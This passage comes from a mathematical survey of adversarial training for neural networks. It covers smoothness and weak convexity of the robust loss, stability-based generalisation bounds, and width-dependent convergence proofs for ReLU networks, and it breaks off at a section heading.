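If $\varepsilon = 0$, the threshold is zero and the gradient vanishes in the limit. For positive $\varepsilon$, the theorem only limits how often large gradients occur. The right-hand side is 1 at $\gamma = 2$, so the bound rules nothing out there, and about 0.05 at $\gamma = 10$. The theorem does not prove that gradients stay large, although they do in the softplus example, where the slope is 1 or $-1$ at every $\theta \ne 1/2$ in the range above.

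Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021), in *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training*, object that the bound does not prove that the robust loss is non-smooth either, because it allows the worst input to move anywhere in the ball. If the worst input moves at most $C$ times as far as the weights, the robust loss is smooth with constant $L + CL_x$. They show that this condition holds locally when the worst input is strictly inside the ball and the loss curves downwards there by at least $c$ in every direction. The constant is then $L + L_x^2/c$. For Euclidean attacks, a similar condition gives the same result on the surface of the ball. They could not extend this to maximum-norm attacks, because the maximum norm is not twice differentiable.

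Making the loss flatter in the input, a common way to improve robustness, reduces $c$, which can raise the constant $L + L_x^2/c$ and make the loss less smooth in the weights. Kanai and colleagues also acknowledge that the result is only local, since an attack may switch between separate maxima, as in the softplus example. A ReLU network with a convex loss cannot meet the condition inside the ball, just as it cannot satisfy strong concavity there.

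Liu and colleagues measured the effect of the attack radius on a ResNet18, a standard ReLU network, trained on CIFAR10. During the first 2,000 updates, larger radii gave smaller gradients, and the weights stayed closer to their starting point. During the last 2,000 updates, the gradient almost vanished in ordinary training, but in adversarial training larger radii left larger gradients. The largest curvatures of the loss at the final weights also increased with the radius.

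To test whether jumps in the attack cause this curvature, researchers moved the trained weights a short distance forwards and backwards along one direction and compared the two perturbations that PGD found for each image. When the direction was random, the two perturbations were almost parallel. They were much less similar when it was the direction of greatest curvature, as would be expected if the worst inputs jump when the weights change.

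### Weak convexity

A function $F$ is $\rho$-weakly convex if $F(W) + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\|W\|^2$ is convex. In *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain why the robust loss is weakly convex if the ordinary loss is smooth in the weights. A function with an $L$-Lipschitz gradient never curves downwards by more than $L$, so adding $\tfrac{L}{2}\|W\|^2$ makes it convex. The same addition works for every perturbation $\delta$, and a maximum of convex functions is convex, so the worst-case loss $\Phi$ is $L$-weakly convex, and so is the robust loss.

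Weak convexity also rescues the gradient that adversarial training computes. If $g$ is the weight gradient at a worst perturbation for $W$, then

$$\Phi(V) \ge \Phi(W) + \langle g, V-W\rangle - \frac{L}{2}\|V-W\|^2 \quad\text{for every } V.$$

This is the subgradient inequality from the linear model with a quadratic error, which is small when $V$ is close to $W$.

A standard argument turns this inequality into a convergence rate. Because a single step can raise the robust loss, the argument tracks a smoothed version of it, the Moreau envelope

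$$M(W) = \min_U \big[L_*(U) + L\|U-W\|^2\big].$$

The bracket is strongly convex in $U$ and therefore has a unique minimiser $\hat U$, and the gradient of the envelope is $\nabla M(W) = 2L(W-\hat U)$. After a training step, $\hat U$ is still a candidate for the new minimum. Inserting it, expanding the square and applying the inequality above gives

$$M(W_{t+1}) \le M(W_t) - \frac{\eta}{2}\|\nabla M(W_t)\|^2 + L\eta^2G^2,$$

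where $G$ bounds the gradient norms. This replaces the descent lemma. With a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, the average of $\|\nabla M(W_t)\|^2$ over $T$ steps falls at rate $1/\sqrt{T}$. When $\|\nabla M(W)\|$ is small, the nearby point $\hat U$ is almost stationary for the robust loss, though its loss may still be large.

### Why ReLU is not weakly convex

ReLU is convex, but $-\sigma(\theta)$ is not weakly convex. For any $c > 0$, the function $-\sigma(\theta) + c\theta^2$ is 0 at $\theta = 0$, and its values at $-h$ and $h$ average $ch^2 - h/2$. Convexity would require this average to be at least 0, which fails for every $h$ between 0 and $1/(2c)$. A larger $c$ shortens this interval but never removes it, because a quadratic cannot offset a sudden drop in slope. The distance penalty of Sinha and colleagues could not offset a sudden rise for the same reason.

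In a network, the direction in which the slope of the loss jumps at a unit's kink depends on the signs of the output weight and the label. Unit $r$ contributes $y\,a_r\,\sigma(\langle w_r,x\rangle + b_r)$ to the margin, and the loss decreases as the margin grows. The slope of the loss therefore drops where the unit switches on if $y a_r$ is positive, which happens when the output weight and the label have the same sign. If the data contain both labels, no choice of signs for the output weights avoids this problem on every example.

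The attack can move such a kink without removing it. For a single unit $\sigma(wx-1)$ with output weight 1, clean input $x=1$, label $+1$ and logistic loss, the slope of the loss drops at $w=1$. When $w$ is positive, an attack of radius 0.2 lowers the input to 0.8, so the worst margin is $\sigma(0.8w-1)$. The kink moves to $w=1.25$, where the slope drops from 0 to $-0.4$.

Liu and colleagues extend their analysis to ReLU by adding two constants to their assumptions. The constant $D_1$ bounds jumps of the gradient as the weights change, and $D_2$ bounds jumps as the input changes. The difference between two gradients of the robust loss is then at most

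$$L\|W-V\| + 2L_x\varepsilon + D_1 + D_2.$$

The threshold in the theorem on stochastic gradient descent rises from $\gamma\varepsilon L_x$ to $\gamma(\varepsilon L_x + \tfrac12 D_1 + \tfrac12 D_2)$. It no longer shrinks to zero with the attack radius $\varepsilon$, so the theorem does not guarantee vanishing gradients even for ordinary training. The bound also does not distinguish upward from downward jumps, although only upward jumps are compatible with weak convexity.

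### Stability of the trained model

Kinks also weaken the generalisation bounds based on uniform stability, which limits how much the loss of the trained model changes when one of the $n$ training examples changes. The proofs follow two training runs on data sets that differ in one example. Suppose that both runs use the same example at some step, and let $g_W$ and $g_V$ be its gradients at their current weights $W$ and $V$. After the step, the squared distance between the runs is

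$$\|W-V\|^2 - 2\eta\langle g_W-g_V,\, W-V\rangle + \eta^2\|g_W-g_V\|^2.$$

If the loss is convex and its gradient is $L$-Lipschitz, the inner product is at least $\|g_W-g_V\|^2/L$, so a step with $\eta \le 1/L$ never increases the distance between the runs. The distance can grow only when the runs reach the exchanged example, which happens in about one step out of $n$ and adds at most $2\eta G$. After $T$ steps the expected distance is at most $2\eta GT/n$, and multiplying by $G$ gives the bound $2G^2\eta T/n$ stated earlier.

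If a convex loss has kinks, the inner product is still non-negative but may be much smaller than the last term. For example, on $|w|$ with step size 0.1, two runs at $0.01$ and $-0.01$ move to $-0.09$ and $0.09$, so the distance between them grows from 0.02 to 0.18. In general, the squared distance can grow by up to $4\eta^2G^2$ at each shared step, and the distance by up to $2\eta G\sqrt{T}$ over the whole run.

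*Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and Gao, 2024) compares two bounds for convex robust losses. Xing, Song and Cheng (2021) treat the robust loss as a general non-smooth function and obtain a generalisation gap of order $G^2\eta\sqrt{T} + G^2\eta T/n$. The first term does not depend on the attack radius, so the bound does not approach the smooth one as the attack weakens. Xiao and colleagues (2022) instead use the gradient bound of Liu and colleagues, a condition called approximate smoothness. Each step on an example shared by both runs then adds at most $2L_x\varepsilon\eta$ to the distance between them, which produces the extra term $2GL_x\varepsilon\eta T$ mentioned earlier.

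This term vanishes as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, but it grows faster in $T$ than the term of Xing and colleagues. With the constants from the argument above, it becomes the larger of the two once $T$ exceeds $(G/(L_x\varepsilon))^2$, which is about 1,100 steps for $G = L_x = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.03$. Xiao and colleagues also prove that, for some approximately smooth functions, the distance between the runs grows at least like $\varepsilon\eta\sqrt{T}$, apart from the term that shrinks with $n$.

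They offer the extra term as an explanation of robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images starts to fall while accuracy on attacked training images still rises. In their CIFAR10 experiments with a constant learning rate, test accuracy fell faster when the attack radius was larger. Their bound also supports early stopping, and the bound halves if the final model uses the average of the weights over all steps.

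However, the explanation depends on a smooth activation. With the constants $D_1$ and $D_2$ of Liu and colleagues, the same proof adds the term $G(D_1+D_2)\eta T$ to the bound. This term is present even without an attack, so the bound would predict similar overfitting in ordinary training, where overfitting is much rarer. Xiao and colleagues justify the smoothness assumption by citing results on very wide networks. Wang and colleagues are more explicit that, with ReLU, the loss is Lipschitz in the weights but the conditions on its gradient require smooth activations. Their bound replaces part of the dependence on $G$ with the variance of the gradients over the data distribution, but it retains the term $2GL_x\varepsilon\eta T$.

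### Stable training without a smooth loss

The 2024 algorithm of Xiao and colleagues removes the $\varepsilon$ term by using strong convexity instead of smoothness. It keeps two sets of weights, $w$ and $u$, and alternates two updates:

1. With $u$ fixed, run stochastic gradient descent on the robust loss of $w$ plus $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w-u\|^2$.
2. Move $u$ part of the way towards the resulting $w$.

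For a convex loss, replacing one training example moves the exact minimiser of the inner problem by at most $2G/(\lambda n)$, even if the loss has kinks. The update of $u$ is a gradient step on a Moreau envelope, which is smooth. If the loss is weakly convex and $\lambda$ is large enough, the generalisation gap after $T$ outer steps is of order $T^q/n$ for some $q < 1$. The proof requires outer steps that shrink like $1/t$ and an inner solution with an error of order $1/n$.

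To isolate the effect of kinks, Xiao and colleagues ran a test without a neural network, fitting a point $w$ to 10-dimensional Gaussian data under the loss $\|w-z\|_1$. As the sample grew from 10 to 100,000, the generalisation gap approached zero with their algorithm but not with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The algorithm's guarantee extends to smooth networks through weak convexity, but not to ReLU networks.

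Zhang, Wang and Arora (2024), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks*, study a network with one hidden layer, fixed output weights $\pm1/\sqrt{m}$ and logistic loss. The activation has slope at most 1 and an $H$-Lipschitz derivative, and all inputs, including perturbed ones, have norm at most $R$. They show that the robust loss is weakly convex with constant

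$$\frac{HR^2}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

Because the logistic loss is convex in the network's output, only the network's curvature in its weights can make the loss non-convex. If the weights of unit $r$ change by $\Delta_r$, its activation differs from the tangent approximation by at most $\tfrac{H}{2}\langle\Delta_r,x\rangle^2$. Multiplying by $1/\sqrt{m}$ and summing over the units gives the constant in the near-convexity bound. A wide network therefore has an almost convex robust loss for attacks of any size.

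If the width is at least $H^2R^4\eta^2(T+1)^2$ and the attack is exact, two runs separate by an amount of order $R\eta\sqrt{T} + R\eta T/n$, as in the convex case. For a step size of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, at most order $n^2$ steps and width of at least order $T$, the best expected robust test loss along the run is at most

$$1.1\,L_{\mathrm{test}}(W) + O\Big(\frac{1+\|W-W_0\|^2}{\sqrt{T}}\Big)$$

for every choice of comparison weights $W$, with $R$ held constant. Here $L_{\mathrm{test}}$ is the robust loss on new data. The result makes no assumption about the data, but it is useful only if some robust network lies at a moderate distance from the starting weights. Zhang, Wang and Arora leave non-smooth activations to future work, since ReLU has no finite $H$.

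### Replacing ReLU with a smooth approximation

The scaled softplus $s_\beta(z) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta z})$ approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows. The gap between them is largest at zero, where it equals $(\ln 2)/\beta$. The derivative of the softplus, $1/(1+e^{-\beta z})$, is also steepest at zero, with slope $\beta/4$. Reducing the maximum gap by a factor of ten therefore increases the smoothness constant $H$ by a factor of ten.

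The table shows the effect on the guaranteed step size and the required width. The step size is $1/H$, from the descent lemma for a function with smoothness constant $H$. The width is what Zhang, Wang and Arora require when $R = 1$ and the step sizes add up to 100.

| $\beta$ | Largest gap to ReLU | $H = \beta/4$ | Guaranteed step size | Required width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.17 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
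| 40 | 0.017 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 million |
| 400 | 0.0017 | 100 | 0.01 | 100 million |

The curvature of a network's loss grows in the same way. For one unit with input 1, label $+1$ and logistic loss, the curvature at $w=0$ is about $-\beta/8$ for large $\beta$. A proof that relies on a smoothness or weak convexity constant therefore cannot extend to the ReLU limit $\beta \to \infty$ with a fixed step size and width. Even with a fixed $\beta$, the curvature grows with the output weights if training changes them too, so the constants hold only while the weights stay bounded.

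These constants describe the worst point, and most units may be far from it. The slope of $s_\beta$ rises from 0 to 1 for every $\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ concentrates this rise in a narrower strip around zero. If the units' arguments have density at most $q$, the average of $s_\beta''$ is at most $q$ for every $\beta$. Proofs for very wide ReLU networks use this by counting the gates that flip near the initial weights. An adversary makes these proofs harder because it can choose inputs that place units on their kinks.

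### Evidence from experiments

When Liu and colleagues trained the same ReLU network without an attack, its gradient almost vanished by the end of training, which suggests that ReLU's kinks do little harm by themselves. ReLU could still make adversarial training worse, and researchers have tried replacing it in several experiments.

*Smooth Adversarial Training* by Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) is the best-known study of smooth activations in adversarial training. They trained networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation in a ResNet-50 raised its accuracy under attack from 33.0% to 42.3% and its clean accuracy by 0.9 points. In a separate test, they kept ReLU for computing the outputs and used a smooth derivative only for the gradients. The network became more robust whether they used the smooth derivative only in the attack or only in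 the weight update. The gain therefore seems to come partly from better attacks during training and partly from better weight gradients.

Replacing ReLU also changes more than the kink. The sigmoid linear unit (SiLU), $z/(1+e^{-z})$, which gave the 42.3%, is negative for negative inputs and has a nonzero slope almost everywhere. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that leaky ReLU, which has a kink, can also reduce the gap between training and test robustness, and attributed the benefit to low curvature, measured approximately for leaky ReLU. Differentiability at zero may therefore not be the decisive property.

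Other methods leave the activation alone and change the training procedure. Liu and colleagues increase the attack radius gradually from zero, so that training starts on a smoother loss. Kanai and colleagues use EntropySGD, which replaces the robust loss with

$$-\log\int \exp\Big(-L_*(U) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\|U-W\|^2\Big)\,dU.$$

The smoothed loss is a soft minimum of the original loss over weights $U$ near $W$. Its gradient is $\lambda$ times the difference between $W$ and a weighted average of $U$. This gradient is provably Lipschitz on bounded sets for any non-negative loss, so the result covers kinks from both ReLU and the attack. In practice, the algorithm has to estimate the average by sampling.

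The table gives accuracy under attack on CIFAR10. The rows use different networks and tests, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Method | Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual radius, Liu and colleagues | PGD, 100 steps | 45.0% | 46.6% |
| EntropySGD, Kanai and colleagues | AutoAttack | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Two sets of weights, Xiao and colleagues | AutoAttack | 50.8% | 51.7% |
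| The same, with the TRADES loss | AutoAttack | 51.9% | 55.2% |

Most of these gains are small, but on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, EntropySGD raised accuracy under PGD from 53.1% to 59.1%. Xiao and colleagues note that averaging the weights during training gives robust accuracy comparable to their algorithm's, although averaging has no stability guarantee for losses with kinks. The improvement may therefore come more from averaging than from the smoothness central to the theory.

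*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, the 2025 paper mentioned earlier, examines a case where a rough loss does more damage. A sparse attack changes only a few pixels, but by any amount. The paper finds that the robust loss is rougher for these attacks than for attacks in the usual norms, and that training with one-step attacks can collapse, leaving the network vulnerable to stronger ones. To prevent this, it combines soft labels, which spread some probability over the wrong classes, with a loss that balances clean and perturbed inputs. Both changes smooth the training loss without replacing the ReLU activations.

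## Staying near the initial weights

For any one input, a wide ReLU network has many units near a kink, but they are a small share of the total. The main convergence proofs for adversarial training of ReLU networks rely on this. They use a network wide enough to fit the data while each unit's weights barely move. Such small changes flip few gates, so the network stays close to a model that is linear in its weights, and the distance argument for linear models applies with a small error. Adversarial training makes this harder to prove because the attacker picks inputs after seeing the weights and can look for ones where many gates are about to flip.

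### The pseudo-network and lazy training

In the network of Zhang and colleagues, which has one hidden layer of $m$ units, the initial weights $w_r^0$ and the biases have independent Gaussian entries with variance $1/m$. Each output weight $a_r$ is $m^{-1/3}$ or $-m^{-1/3}$ with equal probability, and all inputs have Euclidean length 1. Let $g_r^0(x)$ be the gate of unit $r$ on input $x$ at the initial weights. The pseudo-network keeps these gates for good:

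$$\hat f_W(x) = \sum_{r=1}^m a_r\, g_r^0(x)\,\langle w_r - w_r^0,\, x\rangle.$$

The pseudo-network's gates depend on the input but not on the trained weights, so its output is linear in $W$ for every input. Its robust loss is therefore convex, because the convexity argument for linear models requires only linearity in the weights. The pseudo-network is still nonlinear in the input, and its output jumps where a gate switches.

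Small weight changes can add up to a large enough change in the output because the network has many units. If each $w_r$ moves by at most $R/m^{2/3}$, each unit changes the pseudo-network's output by at most $R/m$, so all $m$ units together can change it by up to $R$. With a million units, 784 inputs and $R = 1$, each weight vector moves by less than 0.4% of its length.

Lazy training is training in this regime, where a very wide network fits the data with weights so close to their start that it remains almost linear in them. A kernel describes what such a network learns. At weights $W$, the kernel of two inputs is the inner product of their weight gradients, $\langle \nabla_W f_W(x), \nabla_W f_W(x')\rangle$, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output at the other. As the width goes to infinity in lazy training, this kernel approaches a fixed function, the neural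 tangent kernel (NTK). For one layer of ReLUs without biases, with output weights $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$ and standard Gaussian initial weights, it is

$$K(x, x') = \langle x, x'\rangle\,\frac{\pi - \theta}{2\pi},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the inputs. The fraction is the probability that a random unit is active on both.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) summarises how convergence proofs for ordinary training use the kernel. Suppose the loss is half the sum of squared errors, and let $r$ be the vector of the network's errors on the $n$ training inputs. Under gradient flow, $dr/dt = -K_t r$, where $K_t$ is the $n \times n$ matrix of kernel values at the current weights. If the smallest eigenvalue of $K_t$ stays above some $\lambda > 0$, the errors shrink at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda t}$. The weights then move only a little before the errors vanish. In a wide network, such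 small movements hardly change the kernel, so the eigenvalue stays above $\lambda$.

### Why control at fixed inputs is not enough

Under adversarial training, $r$ contains the errors on perturbed inputs, so it also changes when the attack moves those inputs. This adds a term to the equation for $dr/dt$, or a jump in $r$ if the attack is discontinuous. Gao and colleagues point out that the loss under the attack therefore need not satisfy a Polyak–Łojasiewicz-type inequality.

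The attack can also make the kernel matrix nearly singular. For two inputs of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees, the NTK matrix has $1/2$ on the diagonal and $1/6$ elsewhere, so its smallest eigenvalue is $1/3$. An attack of Euclidean radius 0.44 can turn each input 25 degrees towards the other, leaving an angle of 10 degrees. This reduces the smallest eigenvalue to 0.035 and the guaranteed convergence rate by a factor of almost ten.

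The standard proofs show that few gates flip at $n$ inputs that do not depend on the random initial weights, but an attacker who knows the weights can choose an unusual input that does depend on them. If the units have no biases, then for any $d-1$ of them, where $d$ is the input dimension, some input of length 1 lies on all their kinks. This is less of a problem for the defender when $m$ is much larger than $d$, because $d-1$ units are then a small fraction of the total. To use this fact, a proof must bound the number of flipped gates at every input simultaneously.

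### Counting flipped gates at one input

The count of Zhang and colleagues begins with a single fixed input $x$. The initial argument of unit $r$, $\langle w_r^0, x\rangle + b_r$, is Gaussian with variance $2/m$, so its typical size is of order $1/\sqrt{m}$. Moving $w_r$ by at most $R/m^{2/3}$ changes the argument by at most the same amount, since $x$ has length 1. The gate can therefore flip only if the initial argument lies within $R/m^{2/3}$ of zero. The probability of this is of order

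$$\frac{R/m^{2/3}}{1/\sqrt{m}} = \frac{R}{m^{1/6}}.$$

The units are independent, so at most order $R\,m^{5/6}$ of the $m$ gates can flip, except with a probability exponentially small in $m^{5/6}$.

This count uses only the initial weights. It bounds the number of gates that could flip under any allowed change in the weights, so the bound holds for all weights in the neighbourhood at once, including those that training reaches after many rounds of attacks.

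The difference between the network and the pseudo-network has three parts:

- At a flipped gate, the two models disagree on whether to include the change $\langle w_r - w_r^0, x\rangle$. This costs at most $m^{-1/3}\cdot R/m^{2/3} = R/m$ per flipped gate.
- At a flipped gate, the initial argument of the unit also enters or leaves the sum. It is at most $R/m^{2/3}$, so the cost is again at most $R/m$.
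- The network has a small random output before training, which the pseudo-network leaves out. With high probability it is at most of order $m^{-1/6}$.

Multiplying $R/m$ by $R\,m^{5/6}$ flipped gates gives a total error of order $R^2/m^{1/6}$. The next table sets all constants to 1.

| Width | Flipped gates, $R=1$ | Error, $R=1$ | Flipped gates, $R=3$ | Error, $R=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^6$ | 10% | 0.10 | 30% | 0.90 |
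| $10^9$ | 3.2% | 0.032 | 9.5% | 0.28 |
| $10^{12}$ | 1% | 0.010 | 3% | 0.09 |

Since Zhang and colleagues assume labels between $-1$ and 1, an error of 0.9 makes the bound useless. The sixth root is the reason for the slow progress, because reducing the share of flipped gates by a factor of ten requires a million times as many units. (The Gaussian density gives a constant of about 0.56 for the expected share, so the true figure for a million units and $R=1$ is at most 5.6%.)

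### Covering every input

Both proofs extend the bound to all inputs by using a net, a finite set of inputs that has a member close to every allowed input. The bound is likely to hold at every point of the net if the number of points times the probability of failure at each is small. A net with spacing $1/m$ in $d$ dimensions has roughly $m^d = e^{d\ln m}$ points, so the failure probability at each point must be smaller than $e^{-d\ln m}$.

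Zhang and colleagues note that the earlier bounds for ordinary training fail with a probability that decreases only like $e^{-(\ln m)^c}$ for some constant $c$. With $c = 2$, for example, the net would require $\ln m > d$, and hence a width exponential in the dimension. They prove that the failure probability is at most $\exp(-\Omega(m^{1/3}))$. The condition then becomes $m^{1/3} > d\ln m$ up to constants, so a width of order $d^3$ is enough, apart from logarithmic factors. With constants set to 1 and the 784 inputs of MNIST, the first condition requires about $10^{340}$ units and the second about $10^{13}$.

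The exponent $1/3$ comes from the random output before training, not from the gates. For fixed initial hidden weights, this output is a sum of independent terms with random signs, and its standard deviation is of order $m^{-1/3}$. To exceed the permitted $m^{-1/6}$, the output must deviate by $m^{1/6}$ standard deviations, which has probability about $\exp(-m^{1/3})$.

It remains to handle inputs between the points of the net. The output of the real network changes little over a distance of $1/m$, because ReLU is continuous. The pseudo-network can jump, but over this distance at most order $\sqrt{m}$ of its frozen gates switch, and each switch changes its output by at most $R/m$. The total is of order $R/\sqrt{m}$, which is smaller than the error already present. With high probability, then,

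$$\sup_{x}\,|f_W(x) - \hat f_W(x)| \le O\Big(\frac{R^2}{m^{1/6}}\Big)$$

for all weights in the neighbourhood, provided that $m$ is at least a certain polynomial in $d$.

Gao and colleagues obtain uniform control with a different argument, which covers deep networks. They train $H$ ReLU layers of width $m$ and keep the first matrix and the output weights fixed at their random initial values. Inputs lie on the unit sphere. The neighbourhood $B(R)$ contains all weights for which each trained layer is within $R/\sqrt{m}$ of its initial value in Frobenius norm.

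They treat a shift of the input as a shift of the weights. If $v$ is the input to the first trained layer, $v'$ the input after the attack and $W$ the layer's weight matrix, define

$$\widetilde W = W + \frac{W(v'-v)\,v^\top}{\|v\|^2}.$$

Then $\widetilde W v = Wv'$, so the first trained layer produces the same result with weights $\widetilde W$ and input $v$ as with weights $W$ and input $v'$. All later layers therefore receive the same values and have the same gates. For example, moving the input of a single unit with $w = (1,2)$ from $(1,0)$ to $(0.8,0.6)$ raises its argument from 1 to 2. Keeping the input at $(1,0)$ and changing the weights to $(2,2)$ also raises it to 2.

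An input shift of size $\delta$ corresponds to a weight shift of order $\delta$, so existing results on how gates and gradients respond to weight changes at a fixed input also cover nearby inputs. However, the neighbourhood of the initial weights has radius $R/\sqrt{m}$, which is tiny in a wide network, and a shift of fixed size would take the weights far outside it. Gao and colleagues therefore use this correspondence only over distances up to $R/\sqrt{m}$, and cover the sphere with a net of that spacing. The perturbation set can then be as large as the problem requires, because every perturbed input is close to some point of the net.

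Their bound at each point fails with probability at most $\exp(-\Omega((mR)^{2/3}H))$, up to a factor of order $H$, so a union bound over this net also works at a width polynomial in the dimension. The exponential width that Zhang and colleagues criticise in the earlier paper comes from the proof that the neighbourhood contains a robust network.

### Approximate convexity

Uniform control over gates makes the loss nearly convex in the weights at every input. Take two weight settings $W$ and $V$ in the neighbourhood and any input $x$. Because the loss is convex in the output,

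$$\ell(f_V(x), y) \ge \ell(f_W(x), y) + \ell'(f_W(x), y)\,\big(f_V(x) - f_W(x)\big).$$

If the network were linear in the weights, the difference $f_V(x) - f_W(x)$ would equal $\langle \nabla_W f_W(x), V - W\rangle$, and this would be the ordinary tangent inequality. In a ReLU network, the difference deviates from this value by at most $\|V - W\|$ times the largest change of the gradient between $W$ and $V$. Gao and colleagues bound that change by comparing both gradients with the one at the initial weights. Their conclusion is that, with high probability, for all $W$ and $V$ in $B(R)$, all inputs on the sphere and all labels,

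$$\ell(f_V(x), y) \ge \ell(f_W(x), y) + \langle \nabla_W \ell(f_W(x), y), V-W\rangle - \|V-W\|\cdot O\big((mR)^{1/3}H^{5/2}\sqrt{\log m}\big).$$

The last factor grows with the width, but the distance between two points of the neighbourhood is only of order $R/\sqrt{m}$ for each layer. The whole error term is therefore of order $R^{4/3}H^{5/2}\sqrt{\log m}/m^{1/6}$, which vanishes as the network gets wider.

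### Treating the attack as an opponent

Online learning studies a game over many rounds. In each round the learner chooses weights, an opponent then reveals a loss function, and the learner incurs the loss of those weights. The learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the best fixed weights. If the loss functions are convex with bounded gradients, gradient descent keeps the average regret small whatever the opponent does.

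Gao and colleagues apply this framework to adversarial training. At round $t$ the attack produces the inputs $\tilde x_i = \mathcal{A}(W_t, x_i, y_i)$, and these define the loss function

$$F_t(W) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(f_W(\tilde x_i), y_i).$$

The perturbed inputs are constants in $F_t$, so adversarial training computes the exact gradient of $F_t$ (away from kinks). The argument therefore does not need the chain-rule term that this computation omits.

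Let $W_*$ be the weights in the neighbourhood with the smallest robust loss. Two facts connect $F_t$ with the losses of interest. At the current weights, $F_t(W_t)$ is the loss under the attack, $L_{\mathcal A}(W_t)$. At the comparison weights, $F_t(W_*) \le L_*(W_*)$, because the inputs $\tilde x_i$ are allowed perturbations and $L_*(W_*)$ is the average of the worst losses over all of them. If $\zeta$ is the error in the approximate convexity, the tangent inequality at $W_t$ gives

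$$\langle \nabla F_t(W_t), W_t - W_*\rangle \ \ge\ F_t(W_t) - F_t(W_*) - \zeta \ \ge\ L_{\mathcal A}(W_t) - L_*(W_*) - \zeta.$$

This takes the place of the subgradient inequality in the distance argument for linear models. The rest of that argument is unchanged. For steps of size $\eta$ and gradients of norm at most $G$, it bounds the average loss under the attack over $T$ steps:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}L_{\mathcal A}(W_t) \ \le\ L_*(W_*) + \frac{\|W_0-W_*\|^2}{2\eta T} + \frac{\eta G^2}{2} + \zeta.$$

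The derivation never compares the attack at $W_t$ with the attack at $W_{t+1}$. If a small step makes the attack jump to the opposite corner of the perturbation set, the next round has a different loss function, and the two inequalities hold for that one too. The derivation does not use Danskin's theorem or the smoothness of the robust loss. It allows the attack to be discontinuous or to stop early, and Gao and colleagues note that extending it to randomised attacks is not hard.

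This generality weakens the guarantee, because the left side contains the loss under the training attack, while the right side contains the robust loss. For a rule that leaves all inputs unchanged, the result shows only that ordinary training reaches a clean loss no higher than the best robust loss in the neighbourhood, plus a small error. If the attack is exact, both sides contain the robust loss. For PGD, the result guarantees that PGD, run in the same way, cannot raise the loss much at the best iterate, though a stronger attack might.

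### Smooth activations and ReLU compared

A smooth activation gives a much smaller convexity error. The comparison is easiest for a network with one hidden layer, output weights $\pm1/\sqrt{m}$, initial weights of variance 1 and inputs of length 1. If the derivative of the activation is Lipschitz and the hidden weights have moved a total distance $D$, the weak convexity result of Zhang, Wang and Arora gives an error of order $D^2/\sqrt{m}$.

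With ReLU, the gradient changes through flipped gates, and a short calculation shows how many a given distance can buy. Flipping a unit whose argument is $z$ requires changing that argument by $|z|$, and at a given input the squared changes over all units sum to at most $D^2$. The initial arguments have a roughly constant density near zero, so about $mt$ units lie within $t$ of their kinks. Flipping all of these costs about $mt^3$ in squared distance. Setting $mt^3 = D^2$ gives $t = (D^2/m)^{1/3}$, so a movement of $D$ can flip about $m^{2/3}D^{2/3}$ gates. Each of them changes the gradient by a vector of length $1/\sqrt{m}$ in separate coordinates, so the total change is the square root of their number divided by $\sqrt{m}$:

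$$\frac{\sqrt{m^{2/3}D^{2/3}}}{\sqrt{m}} = \frac{D^{1/3}}{m^{1/6}}.$$

Gao and colleagues also obtain a cube-root dependence on the distance for deep networks. Multiplying the change in the gradient by the distance $D$ gives an error in the loss of order $D^{4/3}/m^{1/6}$ for $m$ ReLUs. With $D = 1$ and constants set to 1, an error of 0.1 requires 100 smooth units or $10^6$ ReLUs, and an error of 0.01 requires 10,000 smooth units or $10^{12}$ ReLUs.

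### Keeping the weights in the neighbourhood

These error bounds hold only near the initial weights, so a proof must also show that training stays there. For deep ReLU networks, Gao and colleagues change the algorithm to project the weights back onto $B(R)$ after each gradient step. Because $B(R)$ is convex and contains $W_*$, the projection never increases the distance to $W_*$, so the distance argument still holds.

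Their theorem for a two-layer network with a smooth activation needs no projection. The quadratic error is proportional to the squared distance from $W_*$, so at each step it only multiplies that squared distance by a factor slightly above 1. Over the whole run, these factors multiply to at most $e \approx 2.72$. If the weights leave the ball of radius $3R$ around the initial weights, their distance to $W_*$ has grown from at most $R$ to at least $2R$, so its square has grown at least fourfold. The error terms alone can't explain that much growth, so the loss under the attack must have come close to $L_*(W_*)$ before the weights left the ball.

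Zhang and colleagues avoid projection for ReLU networks by bounding the length of the path the weights take. The gradient for a single unit has norm at most $|a_r| = m^{-1/3}$, so after $T$ steps each unit's weights have moved at most $\eta T/m^{1/3}$. To reach accuracy $\tau$, they need $T$ of order $R^2/\tau^2$ and $\eta$ of order $\tau/m^{1/3}$, which limits the movement to order $R^2/(\tau m^{2/3})$. Since $T$ does not depend on the width $m$, a large enough $m$ makes this movement as small as the proof requires.

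There is then a mismatch to account for, because the algorithm follows the gradient of the real network, while convexity holds for the pseudo-network. As long as no unit has moved further than $m^{-5/8}$, at most order $n\,m^{7/8}$ units have a gate that differs from its initial value on at least one of the $n$ perturbed inputs. Only these units contribute to the mismatch. Keeping the movement below $m^{-5/8}$ requires a width of at least order $(R^2/\tau)^{24}$. With constants set to 1, this is $10^{24}$ units for $R = 1$ and $\tau = 0.1$.

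The projection in the deep ReLU theorem probably only simplifies the proof. While the loss under the attack exceeds $L_*(W_*)$ by more than $\zeta + \eta G^2/2$, every step brings the weights closer to $W_*$, so they cannot move farther from it until the loss falls to that threshold. This argument should also work on a slightly larger neighbourhood if the network is somewhat wider. Gao and colleagues conjecture that projection is unnecessary in practice.

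### The convergence theorems

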